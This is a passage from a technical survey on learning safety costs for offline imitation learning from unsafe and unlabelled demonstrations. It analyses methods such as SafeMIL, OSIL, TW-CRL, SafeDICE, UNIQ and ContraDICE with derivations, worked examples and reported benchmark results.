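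If a share $a$ of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, a bag of $K$ of them contains at least one safe trajectory with probability $1-(1-a)^K$. Burnwal and colleagues prove that, if all unsafe trajectories have about the same cost, this is also the probability that the unsafe bag has the higher score. A single safe trajectory is then enough, because it pulls its bag's average below that shared cost.

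With varying costs it is not enough. One safe trajectory in a bag of 128 can lower the average by less than 1%, which ordinary variation easily hides. As a test, let unsafe trajectories cost 100 on average with a standard deviation of 30, let safe ones cost 0, and let $a = 0.1$:

| Bag size $K$ | Probability by the formula | Probability when unsafe costs vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 16 | 81% | 78% |
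| 128 | 99.9999% | about 99% |

The formula gives a value that is too low for single trajectories and too high for large bags. The value is too low for single trajectories because the formula counts every comparison between two unsafe drives as a failure, when such a comparison succeeds half the time. Larger bags still help, because averaging reduces the random variation while the difference between the two means stays the same.

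The more important requirement is that the labelled violations resemble the unlabelled ones. If they do, the mixture's average feature counts are $a\bar\Phi_S + (1-a)\bar\Phi_U$, where $\bar\Phi_S$ belongs to the safe trajectories, and the expected gap is

$$\bar\Phi_U - \big(a\bar\Phi_S + (1-a)\bar\Phi_U\big) = a\,\big(\bar\Phi_U - \bar\Phi_S\big).$$

The signal has the same direction as with a clean safe set but only a fraction $a$ of the size, so an unlabelled set can replace an expert set. The sign can flip, though, if the labelled violations are milder than the unlabelled ones. Suppose the labelled violations have an average cost of 60 and the unlabelled violations an average cost of 100. The mixture then averages 90, and larger bags make the wrong ranking more certain. The experiments could not reveal this problem because both groups of violations came from the same top quarter of total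 cost.

Large bags also remove the emphasis on hard pairs. As $K$ grows, each bag's score approaches the average of its set, so all pairs have nearly the same gap and weight. The method then reduces to the plain cost gap, multiplied by a number that shrinks during training.

### Results for SafeMIL

After learning the cost, SafeMIL trains a policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled trajectories, each weighted by $\exp(-C_\theta(\tau)/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, raising a trajectory's learned cost by 1 cuts its weight to about a seventh. The policy therefore copies actions mostly from trajectories with low learned cost.

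Burnwal and colleagues tested this on six DSRL tasks, three with speed limits and three with hazards, using 50 unsafe and 200 unlabelled trajectories for each task. The table gives each policy's true cost minus that of the reference policy, which had the true labels, so lower is better.

| Task | SafeMIL | Best other method | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 1.19 | 6.91 (SafeDICE) | 14.72 |
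| Swimmer-Velocity | 10.16 | 60.43 (ranking without bags) | 89.79 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.86 | 25.68 (ranking without bags) | 38.51 |
| Point-Goal1 | 5.61 | 10.33 (plain cloning) | 10.33 |
| Point-Circle2 | 39.18 | 4.83 (ranking without bags) | 83.38 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.26 | −15.41 (classifier-weighted cloning) | −10.69 |

SafeMIL clearly did best on the three speed-limit tasks, with returns between 0.87 and 0.99 times the reference policy's. On Point-Goal1 it had both the lowest cost and the lowest return. On Point-Button1 every method had a lower cost than the reference policy, and SafeMIL did no better than plain cloning.

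On Point-Circle2, the method labelled "ranking without bags" had about an eighth of SafeMIL's cost, with a slightly lower return (0.88 against 0.94). It trains a reward with the Bradley–Terry loss on single five-step segments, then uses that reward to weight the cloning. The two methods also weight the cloning differently, so the bags may not explain the difference in cost, but the result shows that a learner can work without them.

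The results on bag size are also mixed. On Swimmer-Velocity, safety improved as the bag size $K$ rose from 1 towards 128 and then levelled off, as the theory predicts, but on Point-Goal1, bag sizes of 1 and 8 did slightly better.

Segment length had little effect on safety when Burnwal and colleagues cut trajectories into segments of 1, 5 or 10 steps, keeping $K$ at 128. Safety stayed about the same on Swimmer-Velocity and improved slightly with longer segments on Point-Goal1. Segments from an unsafe trajectory may contain no violation, so their labels are often wrong, but averaging over a large bag compensates for this. Brown and colleagues had accepted the same kind of noise to get more training pairs, cutting 50-step segments from 1,000-step trajectories.

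When each segment is one step long, a bag is a random set of steps from unsafe driving trajectories. Training still works in this case, which shows that the method makes little use of the order of events. It learns which steps are more common in unsafe trajectories, and those steps are not necessarily unsafe.

### Which step was unsafe?

Labeling a trajectory unsafe doesn't identify which of its states are unsafe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) treats the label as a logical statement that at least one state in the trajectory is unsafe. A learner can be certain that a particular state is unsafe only after other demonstrations have shown all the rest to be safe. The state just before it must then be safe, so the learner can be certain only about the outer shell of an unsafe region, as far in as the agent can move in one step.

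A learner that only estimates the probability $c_t$ that each step $t$ is unsafe still needs a rule for combining these probabilities into a label for the whole trajectory. If a trajectory is unsafe whenever at least one step is, and steps are unsafe independently of each other, then it is safe with probability $\prod_t (1-c_t)$. A ranking loss uses the sum or average of $c_t$, so many slightly doubtful steps can outweigh one clear violation. For example, 100 steps with $c_t = 0.05$ sum to 5, while a trajectory that runs one red light ($c_t = 1$) and has 99 steps at 0 sums to 1.

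These choices also differ in which steps they change. Suppose the model rates two steps of a three-step unsafe trajectory as almost certainly safe ($c = 0.01$) and the other as doubtful ($c = 0.5$). For each step, the table shows how fast the loss falls as the network's raw output rises. A sigmoid then turns this output into a probability.

| How steps combine | Loss for an unsafe trajectory | Each step at 0.01 | The step at 0.5 |
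|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most suspicious step counts | $-\log \max_t c_t$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| At least one step is unsafe | $-\log\big(1-\prod_t(1-c_t)\big)$ | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Sum of costs, undecided pair | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Every step inherits the label | $-\sum_t \log c_t$ | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The "at least one" rule pushes hardest on the step that already looks suspicious, while giving every step the trajectory's label pushes hardest on the steps that look safest. The ranking loss also pushes hardest on the suspicious step, but only because a sigmoid bounds the cost. With an unbounded cost, it would push equally on all three steps.

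At the start of training, every step in an unsafe trajectory looks equally likely to be unsafe, so no rule can single one out from that trajectory alone. Doing so requires comparison trajectories that also contain the ordinary steps.

The "at least one" rule is harder to train on long trajectories. If the model gives each of 1,000 steps a 99% chance of being safe, multiplying these probabilities gives the whole trajectory only a 0.004% chance of being safe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) reports that this collapse makes the gradients unstable. In that paper, the evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state anywhere in it, but the training loss gives every step the segment's label. The best solution then marks a step as unsafe if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

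The only error this shortcut introduces is assigning cost to harmless steps. An unsafe step never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so it always gets a cost, but a harmless step also gets one if it mostly occurs near violations. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost cannot understate a policy's true cost when the labelled data cover every state. But it can make the agent needlessly cautious, and only labels on single steps are guaranteed to remove the error. In their experiments, one label per episode was enough for several speed and position limits. They labelled every step for driving and for tasks with small obstacles. In driving, the untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment as unsafe.

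*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a network to estimate the chance that a trajectory has stayed within the rules as a product of one factor per step. The network reads the trajectory in order and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, so costs add up over the trajectory. A lower limit on the factors keeps training stable. On simulated robots, the learned cost usually peaked near the step at which the true total cost crossed its limit, and was low on steps whose true cost was zero.

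This is the most direct evidence that a learner can locate a violation from labels on whole trajectories, but it has two limitations. First, the step that crosses a limit on total cost need not be worse than the steps before it. If 26 equal violations exceed a limit of 25, the last is no more dangerous than the first. Second, Low and colleagues kept collecting and labelling new trajectories during training, between about 2,700 and 5,800 per task in their main results, whereas SafeMIL has 50 labelled trajectories and cannot collect more.

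Sometimes a trajectory is unsafe even though no single step in it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) defines a trajectory as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe stretch. For example, following another car a little too closely may be acceptable for one second but not for thirty. A cost that depends only on the present state and action cannot represent this unless the state includes some history.

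Neighbouring steps also resemble each other, which makes them hard to tell apart. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which is about scoring the steps of a chain of reasoning, notes that this resemblance violates a common assumption in multiple-instance learning that the members of a bag are largely independent.

### OSIL

*OSIL* uses the resemblance between neighbouring steps in training. Burnwal and colleagues split the cost model into an encoder and a linear head. The encoder $f$ turns each state-action pair into a vector $z$ of length 1, with 128 components in the experiments, and the head turns $z$ into a cost between 0 and 1. They train the model on short segments, usually of five steps, by minimising the sum of two losses.

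One is the Bradley–Terry loss, which ranks a segment from the unsafe set above a segment from the unlabelled set. The other shapes the encoder. For a step $t$ in a segment $\tau$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\frac{1}{|\tau|-1}\sum_{t'\in\tau,\,t'\neq t}\log\frac{\exp(z_t\cdot z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k \exp(z_t\cdot z_k/\eta)},$$

where $k$ runs over the steps of all segments in the training batch. The product $z_t\cdot z_{t'}$ is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss falls as steps from one segment move together and steps from different segments move apart. With $\eta = 0.1$, a matching pair counts $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much as a pair at right angles.

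The word *contrastive* has two meanings in this field, and OSIL uses a loss of each kind. In representation learning, a contrastive loss compares similar and dissimilar items, which here are steps from the same segment and steps from different segments. In work on demonstrations, "contrastive" often means comparing good behaviour with bad, as the ranking loss does. The first loss doesn't use the safety labels, so only the ranking loss contains information about safety.

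To train the policy, Burnwal and colleagues first learn a *cost critic* $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It learns by making its estimate for each recorded step agree with the step's learned cost plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The policy then minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

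The left term is behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data, and the right term penalises a high expected cost from the starting states $s_0$. The multiplier $\alpha$ automatically becomes about 2.7 times as large if the critic's cost estimate for the policy's first action is 1 higher than for the recorded one, and it shrinks if the policy's action has a lower estimated cost.

Burnwal and colleagues have no reward to train on, so they use behaviour cloning instead. They prove that a policy's return cannot fall far below that of the recorded behaviour if the two choose similar actions in every state. In practice, they control only the average difference over recorded states, and the argument is useful only if the recorded behaviour does the task well.

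### OSIL's results, and a possible blur

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six tasks used for SafeMIL, but with a more realistic mixture of trajectories. The unlabelled set contained every DSRL trajectory with more than half the maximum reward, whatever its cost, and the 50 unsafe trajectories came from the top 30% by cost. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the next best method and about as safe as a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks. Burnwal and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that trajectories have either low or high costs. They did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL.

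They then varied the data and the loss:

- **Unsafe trajectories.** On Point-Circle2, reducing the unsafe set from 50 to 20, 10 and 5 trajectories gradually made the policy less safe, though it stayed ahead of the other methods.
- **Wrong labels.** OSIL also stayed ahead there when 20% of the "unsafe" trajectories were random ones from the unlabelled set. Its safety declined as the share rose towards 50%.
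- **True costs.** Replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and improved the results on Point-Circle2. On the other two navigation tasks, the learned cost also gave low-cost policies, but with a lower return.
- **Unsafe and unsuccessful.** On the two tasks where they tried unsafe trajectories that also did the task badly, neither OSIL nor any of the other methods learned a safe policy.

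The last result implies that only some failures are useful. There are many ways to do a task badly, such as standing still or driving in circles, and 50 examples cover few of them. Competent but reckless drives are much more informative, because they differ from the other demonstrations mainly in the violation.

Removing the loss that pulls steps together made the policies less safe on average and on every task except Swimmer-Velocity. It is not obvious why the loss helps, since it may make the unsafe step harder to identify. Suppose a car runs a red light in the third step of a five-step segment. If the encoder gives all five steps the same vector, the linear head has to give them the same cost, and a true pattern of $(0,0,1,0,0)$ becomes $(0.2,0.2,0.2,0.2,0.2)$.

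The published comparison of learned and true costs cannot detect such blurring, because it uses whole-trajectory totals, and both patterns add up to 1. The learned totals tracked the true ones well on three tasks and only partly on Swimmer-Velocity, Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1. On Point-Circle2, Burnwal and colleagues tried segment lengths from 2 to 30 steps and found that shorter segments gave better results. This is what we would expect from blurring, but it also fits their own explanation that steps close in time are more alike.

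Blurring the cost over five steps probably does little harm when violations last. A robot that exceeds a speed limit usually does so for many steps in a row, so neighbouring steps should have similar costs. Some blurring may even help, because it assigns cost to the steps leading up to a hazard, while the agent can still turn away. Blurring would matter more for a momentary violation, such as crossing a stop line.

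A bigger worry is that the loss could strengthen the coincidences that already distort the cost gap. Darkness, rain and the type of car stay constant during a drive, so they make the steps of one segment similar to each other and different from those of other segments. The loss encourages the encoder to keep such features. It discourages keeping a red light that lasts one step, because that makes the step differ from the rest of its segment. The simulated tasks have no weather or time of day, so they don't test this.

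### Weighting steps by time

Neither loss in OSIL uses the position of a step within its trajectory. *TW-CRL* does, on the assumption that a failure ends in a *trap state*, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. A robot that has pushed an object off a table is in one. The later a step comes in a failed trajectory, the more likely it is that the agent is already trapped. The method turns this into a weight $w(t)$ for step $t$ of $T$, based on an assumed chance $p_t$ of falling into a trap at that step:

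$$p_t = \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}, \qquad w(t) = 1 - (1-p_t)^t .$$

With $T = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5, 0.97 at step 8 and 1 at the end. A neural network learns by ordinary regression to predict a cost of $+w(t)$ for each step of a failure and $-w(t)$ for each step of a success. The paper uses a reward, so the signs here are reversed to give a cost. If failures and successes pass through a state at the same time and equally often, the targets there average to zero.

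The formula is exact if the chance of falling into a trap is the same at every step, but *TW-CRL* uses a chance that grows with time, which makes the formula a heuristic. The exact calculation would then multiply the chances of avoiding a trap at all earlier steps. The published settings also make the weights rise very steeply. In the maze tasks, where $\alpha = 2$ and $T = 300$, only the last four steps have a weight above one half. If a trapped agent stays in the same place until time runs out, those final steps are enough to locate the trap.

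The method starts with only successful demonstrations, 35 of them in the two mazes with traps, and collects failures as the agent explores, so it is not an offline method. Its average return in the first maze was 253, against 196 for the best alternative, and in the second, harder maze it was 201 against 114. On the other six tasks it did better than or about as well as the best alternative. In the first maze, the agent also found a shortcut that no demonstrator had used. All these figures measure success at the task rather than a separate safety cost.

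Replacing the weights with constants of $+1$ and $-1$, which gives every step its trajectory's label, slowed learning and lowered the final return in both mazes, with a larger drop in the harder one. Training on only successes or only failures was also slower than training on both. So a step's timing does help locate a failure, provided that failures end the way the formula assumes. *TW-CRL* acknowledges that the method suits navigation better than repetitive movements such as running, and that it needs tuning for each new task.

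The assumption holds for a crash, which ends the drive, but not for a red-light violation. If the driver runs the light halfway through the drive and then parks normally, the violation gets almost no weight. Parking gets the most weight, but the successful drives also end with parking, so they cancel that weight.

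## Costs from density ratios

The crudest way to label the steps of a trajectory is to give every step the trajectory's label. Learning a cost then becomes ordinary classification, in which a network $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a single state-action pair came from an unsafe trajectory rather than an expert one. The output of a perfectly trained classifier is a simple function of the *density ratio*, which is the pair's frequency in the unsafe data divided by its frequency in the expert data. Several offline methods build on this ratio.

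### What the classifier learns

Let $d_U$ and $d_E$ be the occupancy distributions of the unsafe and expert data. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{d_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big].$$

A single pair contributes $d_U\log D + d_E\log(1-D)$. Its derivative with respect to $D$ is $d_U/D - d_E/(1-D)$, and setting this to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)+d_E(s,a)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(s,a)}{1-D^*(s,a)} = \log\frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)}.$$

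The left side of the second equation is the network's raw output, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability, so that output can be used directly as a cost. It is zero for pairs that are equally common in both sets, so ordinary steps in an unsafe drive add no cost, just as they cancel out in the cost gap.

Choices other than the log ratio are possible. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists several rewards that other methods compute from a density ratio, each of which corresponds to minimising a different divergence.

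A classifier needs plenty of data to get near this optimum. With too little, it can memorise the two sets, as a flexible cost model can, and its raw outputs then grow without limit. Jang and colleagues restrain their classifier with a gradient penalty. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) also warns that density ratios can become ill-conditioned when the offline data barely cover the expert's behaviour, so that small errors in the data cause large errors in the ratio.

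### A safe action with a high cost

The next problem affects even the exact ratio, so more data would not fix it. Suppose the experts are quick as well as safe, so they rarely crawl round corners, while one of the unsafe drivers is a nervous beginner who crawls round every corner and then runs a red light. The table gives each behaviour's share of all recorded steps.

| | Unsafe drives | Expert drives | Ratio | Cost (log ratio) | Difference in share |
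|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 93% | 97.8% | 0.95 | −0.05 | −4.8 points |
| Following slightly too closely | 6% | 2% | 3 | 1.10 | 4 points |
| Crawling round a corner | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.6 points |
| Running a red light | 0.2% | 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.2 points |

Crawling is safe, but it has a higher cost than following too closely because the ratio measures how typical an action is of one group of drivers, and experts can avoid an action because it is slow. The cost gap would also push up the cost of crawling, but much more weakly than the cost of following too closely, because the gap's gradient depends on the difference in the last column.

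Negative costs cause the same problem as in the cost gap. About 22 steps of ordinary driving would cancel the cost of one step of following too closely.

Since $d(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$, the log ratio splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)} = \log\frac{d_U(s)}{d_E(s)} + \log\frac{\pi_U(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}.$$

The first part depends only on the state, and the second on the choice of action in that state. In the earlier example of the daytime expert, dark steps were four times as common in the unsafe drives, so the first part adds an average of about $\log 4 = 1.39$ to dark steps. Seo and colleagues avoid penalising rare safe actions by considering only whether the safe data contain a state-action pair, not how often.

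Minimising this cost also fails to reproduce the expert's behaviour, because expected cost is lowest for a policy that spends all its time on the pairs with the lowest ratio, such as one quiet stretch of road that experts use and unsafe drivers do not. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes the same tendency for a reward computed from a classifier. It proves that the best policy's behaviour can be recovered under certain conditions, including a limit on how much any policy can gain by concentrating on a few high-reward pairs.

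### When the safe examples carry no label

Often the learner has labelled unsafe trajectories and an unlabelled mixture of safe and unsafe ones, but no expert set. Statisticians call this *positive-unlabelled learning*. The "positive" class is the one with labels, which here is the unsafe class.

Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of the mixture, and let $d_S$ be the occupancy distribution of its safe part. If the labelled unsafe trajectories are typical of the unlabelled ones, the mixture is

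$$d_M = \kappa\, d_U + (1-\kappa)\, d_S.$$

A classifier trained on unsafe against unlabelled pairs gives the ratio $r = d_U/d_M$. Solving for $d_S$ then gives the ratio that the learner needs:

$$\frac{d_U}{d_S} = \frac{(1-\kappa)\,r}{1-\kappa r}.$$

Suppose half the mixture is unsafe and the safe drivers behave like the experts in the table. Following too closely then makes up 4% of the mixture and 6% of the unsafe data, so $r = 1.5$. The cost depends on the share that the learner assumes:

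| Assumed unsafe share $\kappa$ | Ratio of unsafe to safe | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.79 |
| 0.7 | −9 | undefined |

If the share is wrong but the formula still gives positive ratios, the costs keep their order and signs, because the ratio rises with $r$ and equals 1 when $r = 1$. However, their sizes change, and so does the number of small violations that add up to a large one.

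The mixture alone does not determine $\kappa$, and *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives a short proof. Applied to driving, the argument is that the same hundred unlabelled drives could consist of 40 unsafe and 60 safe ones, or of 30 unsafe ones and 70 that count as safe, 10 of which look exactly like the unsafe drives.

The usual remedy is to assume *irreducibility*, meaning that the safe distribution is not itself a mixture containing the unsafe one. This rules out the second description and makes $\kappa$ the largest share that fits the data. Even then, estimates can converge to the true share arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, according to *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021).

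Stronger assumptions make $\kappa$ easier to estimate. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) discusses the assumption that some region of the data contains the labelled class and essentially nothing from the other. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists several versions of this assumption. In driving, the region might be running a red light. If safe drivers never do this, every such step in the mixture comes from an unsafe driver, so $d_M/d_U$ at that state-action pair is exactly $\kappa$. In the example, this ratio is $0.1\%/0.2\% = 0.5$.

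### SafeDICE

Jang and colleagues apply this approach to imitation in *SafeDICE*. The last four letters stand for "distribution correction estimation", a family of methods that learn how much to reweight recorded data. They considered training the policy to maximise its KL divergence from the unsafe data, but rejected this because the divergence has no upper bound and can blow up during training. Instead, they subtract the unsafe part of the mixture and imitate the rest:

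$$\min_\pi\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(d_\pi \,\Big\|\, \frac{d_M - \kappa\, d_U}{1-\kappa}\Big).$$

(In their notation, U stands for the unlabelled data, N for the non-preferred data and $\alpha$ for the share.) If $D$ is the output of the classifier for unsafe against unlabelled pairs, then $r = D/(1-D)$. Their reward is the log ratio of safe to unlabelled behaviour, so the corresponding cost is its negative:

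$$c(s,a) = -\log\frac{d_M-\kappa\, d_U}{(1-\kappa)\,d_M} = -\log\frac{1-(1+\kappa)D}{(1-\kappa)(1-D)}.$$

The logarithm is defined only if $\kappa$ is smaller than $d_M/d_U$ at every pair. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the red-light share in the estimated safe data would be proportional to $0.1\% - 0.6\times0.2\%$, which is negative. The same $\kappa$ causes no such error for following too closely, so a single distinctive violation can make the logarithm undefined even when everything else looks normal.

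Jang and colleagues therefore choose the largest share that keeps every value non-negative:

$$\hat\kappa = \min_{(s,a)}\frac{d_M(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)} = \kappa + (1-\kappa)\,m, \qquad m = \min_{(s,a)} \frac{d_S(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}.$$

In practice they take the minimum of $1/D - 1$ over the unlabelled data and subtract $10^{-5}$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With exact ratios, $\hat\kappa$ is correct if there is at least one violation that safe drivers never commit, and too high otherwise. Suppose safe drivers run red lights a tenth as often as unsafe drivers. Then $m = 0.1$ and $\hat\kappa = 0.55$, and the estimated safe distribution contains no red-light running and only about 1.6% following too closely, instead of 2%, so it makes safe drivers look more cautious than they are.

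Jang and colleagues prove a bound on this error in total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If $m \le \epsilon$, their bound is $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. However, the proof has a sign error. It uses $(1-\kappa)(1+m)$ for $1-\hat\kappa$ instead of $(1-\kappa)(1-m)$. Correcting this gives a bound of $\epsilon$, which is almost the same when $\epsilon$ is small.

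To find the policy, Jang and colleagues optimise over occupancy distributions. A constraint ensures that some policy could produce the result: the visits to each state must match the arrivals from other states plus any starts there. The multiplier $\nu(s)$ on this constraint acts as an estimate of the state's value. For any $\nu$, the best weight on a recorded pair has an exact formula,

$$w(s,a) = \exp\big(-c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s) - 1\big),$$

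so only $\nu$ remains to be learned, by a single convex minimisation. The policy then comes from behaviour cloning on the unlabelled data with these weights. A step can have a low weight because it leads to bad states later, even if its own cost is low.

### How well SafeDICE works

Jang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks with limits on position or joint speed, and on two navigation tasks with hazards. The data came from one policy that kept to the limits and one that ignored them. The learner had 10 to 80 labelled unsafe trajectories and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled ones. The table shows the share of test runs that broke the limit. The last column is for COptiDICE, an offline method that had the true rewards and costs.

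| Task | Plain cloning | Classifier-weighted cloning | SafeDICE | COptiDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 48% | 47% | 34% | 6% |
| Walker | 22% | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| Quadruped | 38% | 34% | 24% | 16% |
| Goal | 38% | 31% | 21% | 32% |
| Button | 49% | 47% | 30% | 58% |

SafeDICE had fewer violations than every other method without true costs, and fewer than COptiDICE on three of the five tasks. Its return was within about two points of plain cloning's on every task except Button, where SafeDICE scored 71 and cloning scored 89. Some loss was to be expected on Button, because the safe demonstrations there earned less than half as much as the unsafe ones.

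On Walker, the automatically chosen share beat every fixed value that Jang and colleagues tried. SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as the labelled set shrank from 50 trajectories to 5. In a small grid world, it also learned the safe route when the labelled and unlabelled violations contained two kinds of bad behaviour in different proportions.

Later tests, including the OSIL experiments, have been less favourable to SafeDICE. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) compared it with plain cloning on four navigation tasks, each with three mixtures of safe and unsafe trajectories. When half the trajectories were safe, SafeDICE's average cost was 12% to 28% below cloning's. When one in five or one in seventeen was safe, it was at most 5% below, and on one task it was slightly higher.

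The formula suggests two reasons. First, recovering $d_S$ means dividing by $1-\kappa$, so when only one trajectory in seventeen is safe, any error in the numerator becomes 17 times as large. Second, $\hat\kappa$ depends on the most extreme classifier output. If the classifier wrongly assigns one unlabelled pair a 99% probability of being unsafe, $\hat\kappa$ drops to about 0.01, almost nothing is subtracted, and the method becomes plain cloning. Neither paper reports $\hat\kappa$, so the second explanation is untested.

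### Moving away from the unsafe data

*UNIQ* trains the policy to maximise its distance from the unsafe data while keeping its actions fairly random, and does not try to recover the safe part of the mixture. It learns a reward that is low on unsafe data and high where the policy goes, with a penalty on extreme values that keeps the distance finite. Hoang and colleagues use $d_U/d_M$ to reweight the unlabelled steps to stand in for the scarce unsafe ones, and obtain the policy by weighted cloning. UNIQ had the lowest average cost in all twelve settings and met the cost limit in five, while no other method met it in any. But its return fell sharply on the harder tasks, since a policy can easily differ from the unsafe data by hardly moving. With the equal mixture on Point-Button, UNIQ had a cost of 12 and a return of 8.8, against 67 and 23.0 for SafeDICE. The safe demonstrator's average return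 was 15.6. A later paper by the same researchers, *No Experts, No Problem* (2025), appears to be the published version of this work.

### ContraDICE

An expert set can provide the missing pull towards competent behaviour. In *ContraDICE*, which Hoang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, the learner has a few expert trajectories, a small set of bad ones and a large unlabelled set. It looks for the occupancy distribution $d$ that minimises

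$$f(d) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_E) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_U).$$

Subtracting a convex function usually destroys convexity. Here it does not, because both divergences contain the same curved term, $d\log d$. Writing out the logarithms gives

$$f(d) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d\log d \;+\; \sum_{s,a} d\,\big(\alpha\log d_U - \log d_E\big).$$

The function $x\log x$ is convex and the second sum is linear in $d$, so the objective is convex for $\alpha \le 1$. Hoang and colleagues point out that convexity may fail for other divergences, for instance at pairs the expert never visits.

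At $\alpha = 1$ the curved term disappears, and ContraDICE minimises only the expected value of $\log(d_U/d_E)$, the classifier cost from the start of this section. Nothing then stops the policy from concentrating on a few pairs. At $\alpha = 0$ the method only imitates the expert.

But convexity does not guarantee a finite minimum. If an expert visits a pair that never occurs in the unsafe data, the second divergence is infinite for any policy that also visits it, and $f$ falls to minus infinity. Jang and colleagues rejected maximising a KL divergence because of the same problem. In practice, the classifiers' finite outputs hide it.

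**The correction term.** The formula still contains distributions that the learner cannot evaluate directly. Hoang and colleagues pool the expert and unlabelled data into a reference distribution $d_R$ and add and subtract $\log d_R$ inside each divergence. The result is

$$f(d) = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_R) - \mathbb{E}_d[\Psi], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d_E}{d_R} - \alpha\log\frac{d_U}{d_R}.$$

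The first term keeps the policy close to the recorded data. The second rewards pairs that are common in the expert data and rare in the bad data, so $-\Psi$ acts as a cost. The ratios come from two classifiers, one trained to distinguish expert data from pooled data and the other to distinguish bad data from pooled data. In the published algorithm, the classifiers take only the state that follows an action as input, so two actions that lead to the same state have the same $\Psi$.

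If any distribution were achievable, the best one would be proportional to $d_R\exp(\Psi/(1-\alpha))$. The exponential is therefore the factor by which the method tries to make a pair more common. In terms of the two ratios it is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\Psi}{1-\alpha}\Big) = \Big(\frac{d_E}{d_R}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big(\frac{d_U}{d_R}\Big)^{-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Take a good pair that is twice as common in the expert data as in the pool and a tenth as common in the bad data. Compare it with a doubtful pair that is half as common in the expert data and twice as common in the bad data:

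| $\alpha$ | Weight of the good pair (ratios 2 and 0.1) | Weight of the doubtful pair (ratios 0.5 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 320,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | about $10^{12}$ | 0.000002 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, one pair can outweigh the rest of the dataset, and classifier errors have a much larger effect on the weights. If the estimate of $d_U/d_R$ is half the true value, the weight is multiplied by 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and by 512 at $\alpha = 0.9$. Hoang and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.4$ or $0.6$ for 14 of their 18 datasets.

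**Removing an exponential.** As in SafeDICE, the solution must be an occupancy distribution that some policy can produce. The multipliers on that constraint form a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the long-term value of an action. Let $T(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ be the part of this value that comes from the present step, where $V$ is the value of a state. Training then involves the average over the pooled data of

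$$(1-\alpha)\exp\Big(\frac{\Psi - T}{1-\alpha}\Big).$$

This is unstable because $T$ changes during training and sits inside an exponential that $1-\alpha$ makes steeper. Hoang and colleagues split off the factor $\exp(\Psi/(1-\alpha))$ and apply the inequality $e^t \ge 1+t$ to the rest:

$$(1-\alpha)\exp\Big(\frac{\Psi-T}{1-\alpha}\Big) \;\ge\; \exp\Big(\frac{\Psi}{1-\alpha}\Big)\,\big(1-\alpha-T\big).$$

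The right side is linear in $T$. The exponential of $\Psi$ is now a fixed weight that the learner can calculate once the classifiers are trained. The new objective is convex in $Q$, and training no longer needs to optimize the policy and $Q$ against each other. An added penalty of $T^2/2$ stops the learned values from growing without limit.

The two sides are equal only when $T = 0$, so the bound can be loose. Training also minimises over $Q$, and lowering a lower bound does not necessarily lower the original objective. The argument for the replacement is therefore mostly practical. Hoang and colleagues also tried keeping the original exponential and clipping its input to the range −7 to 7. This prevented numerical failures, but performance dropped and some tasks failed completely.

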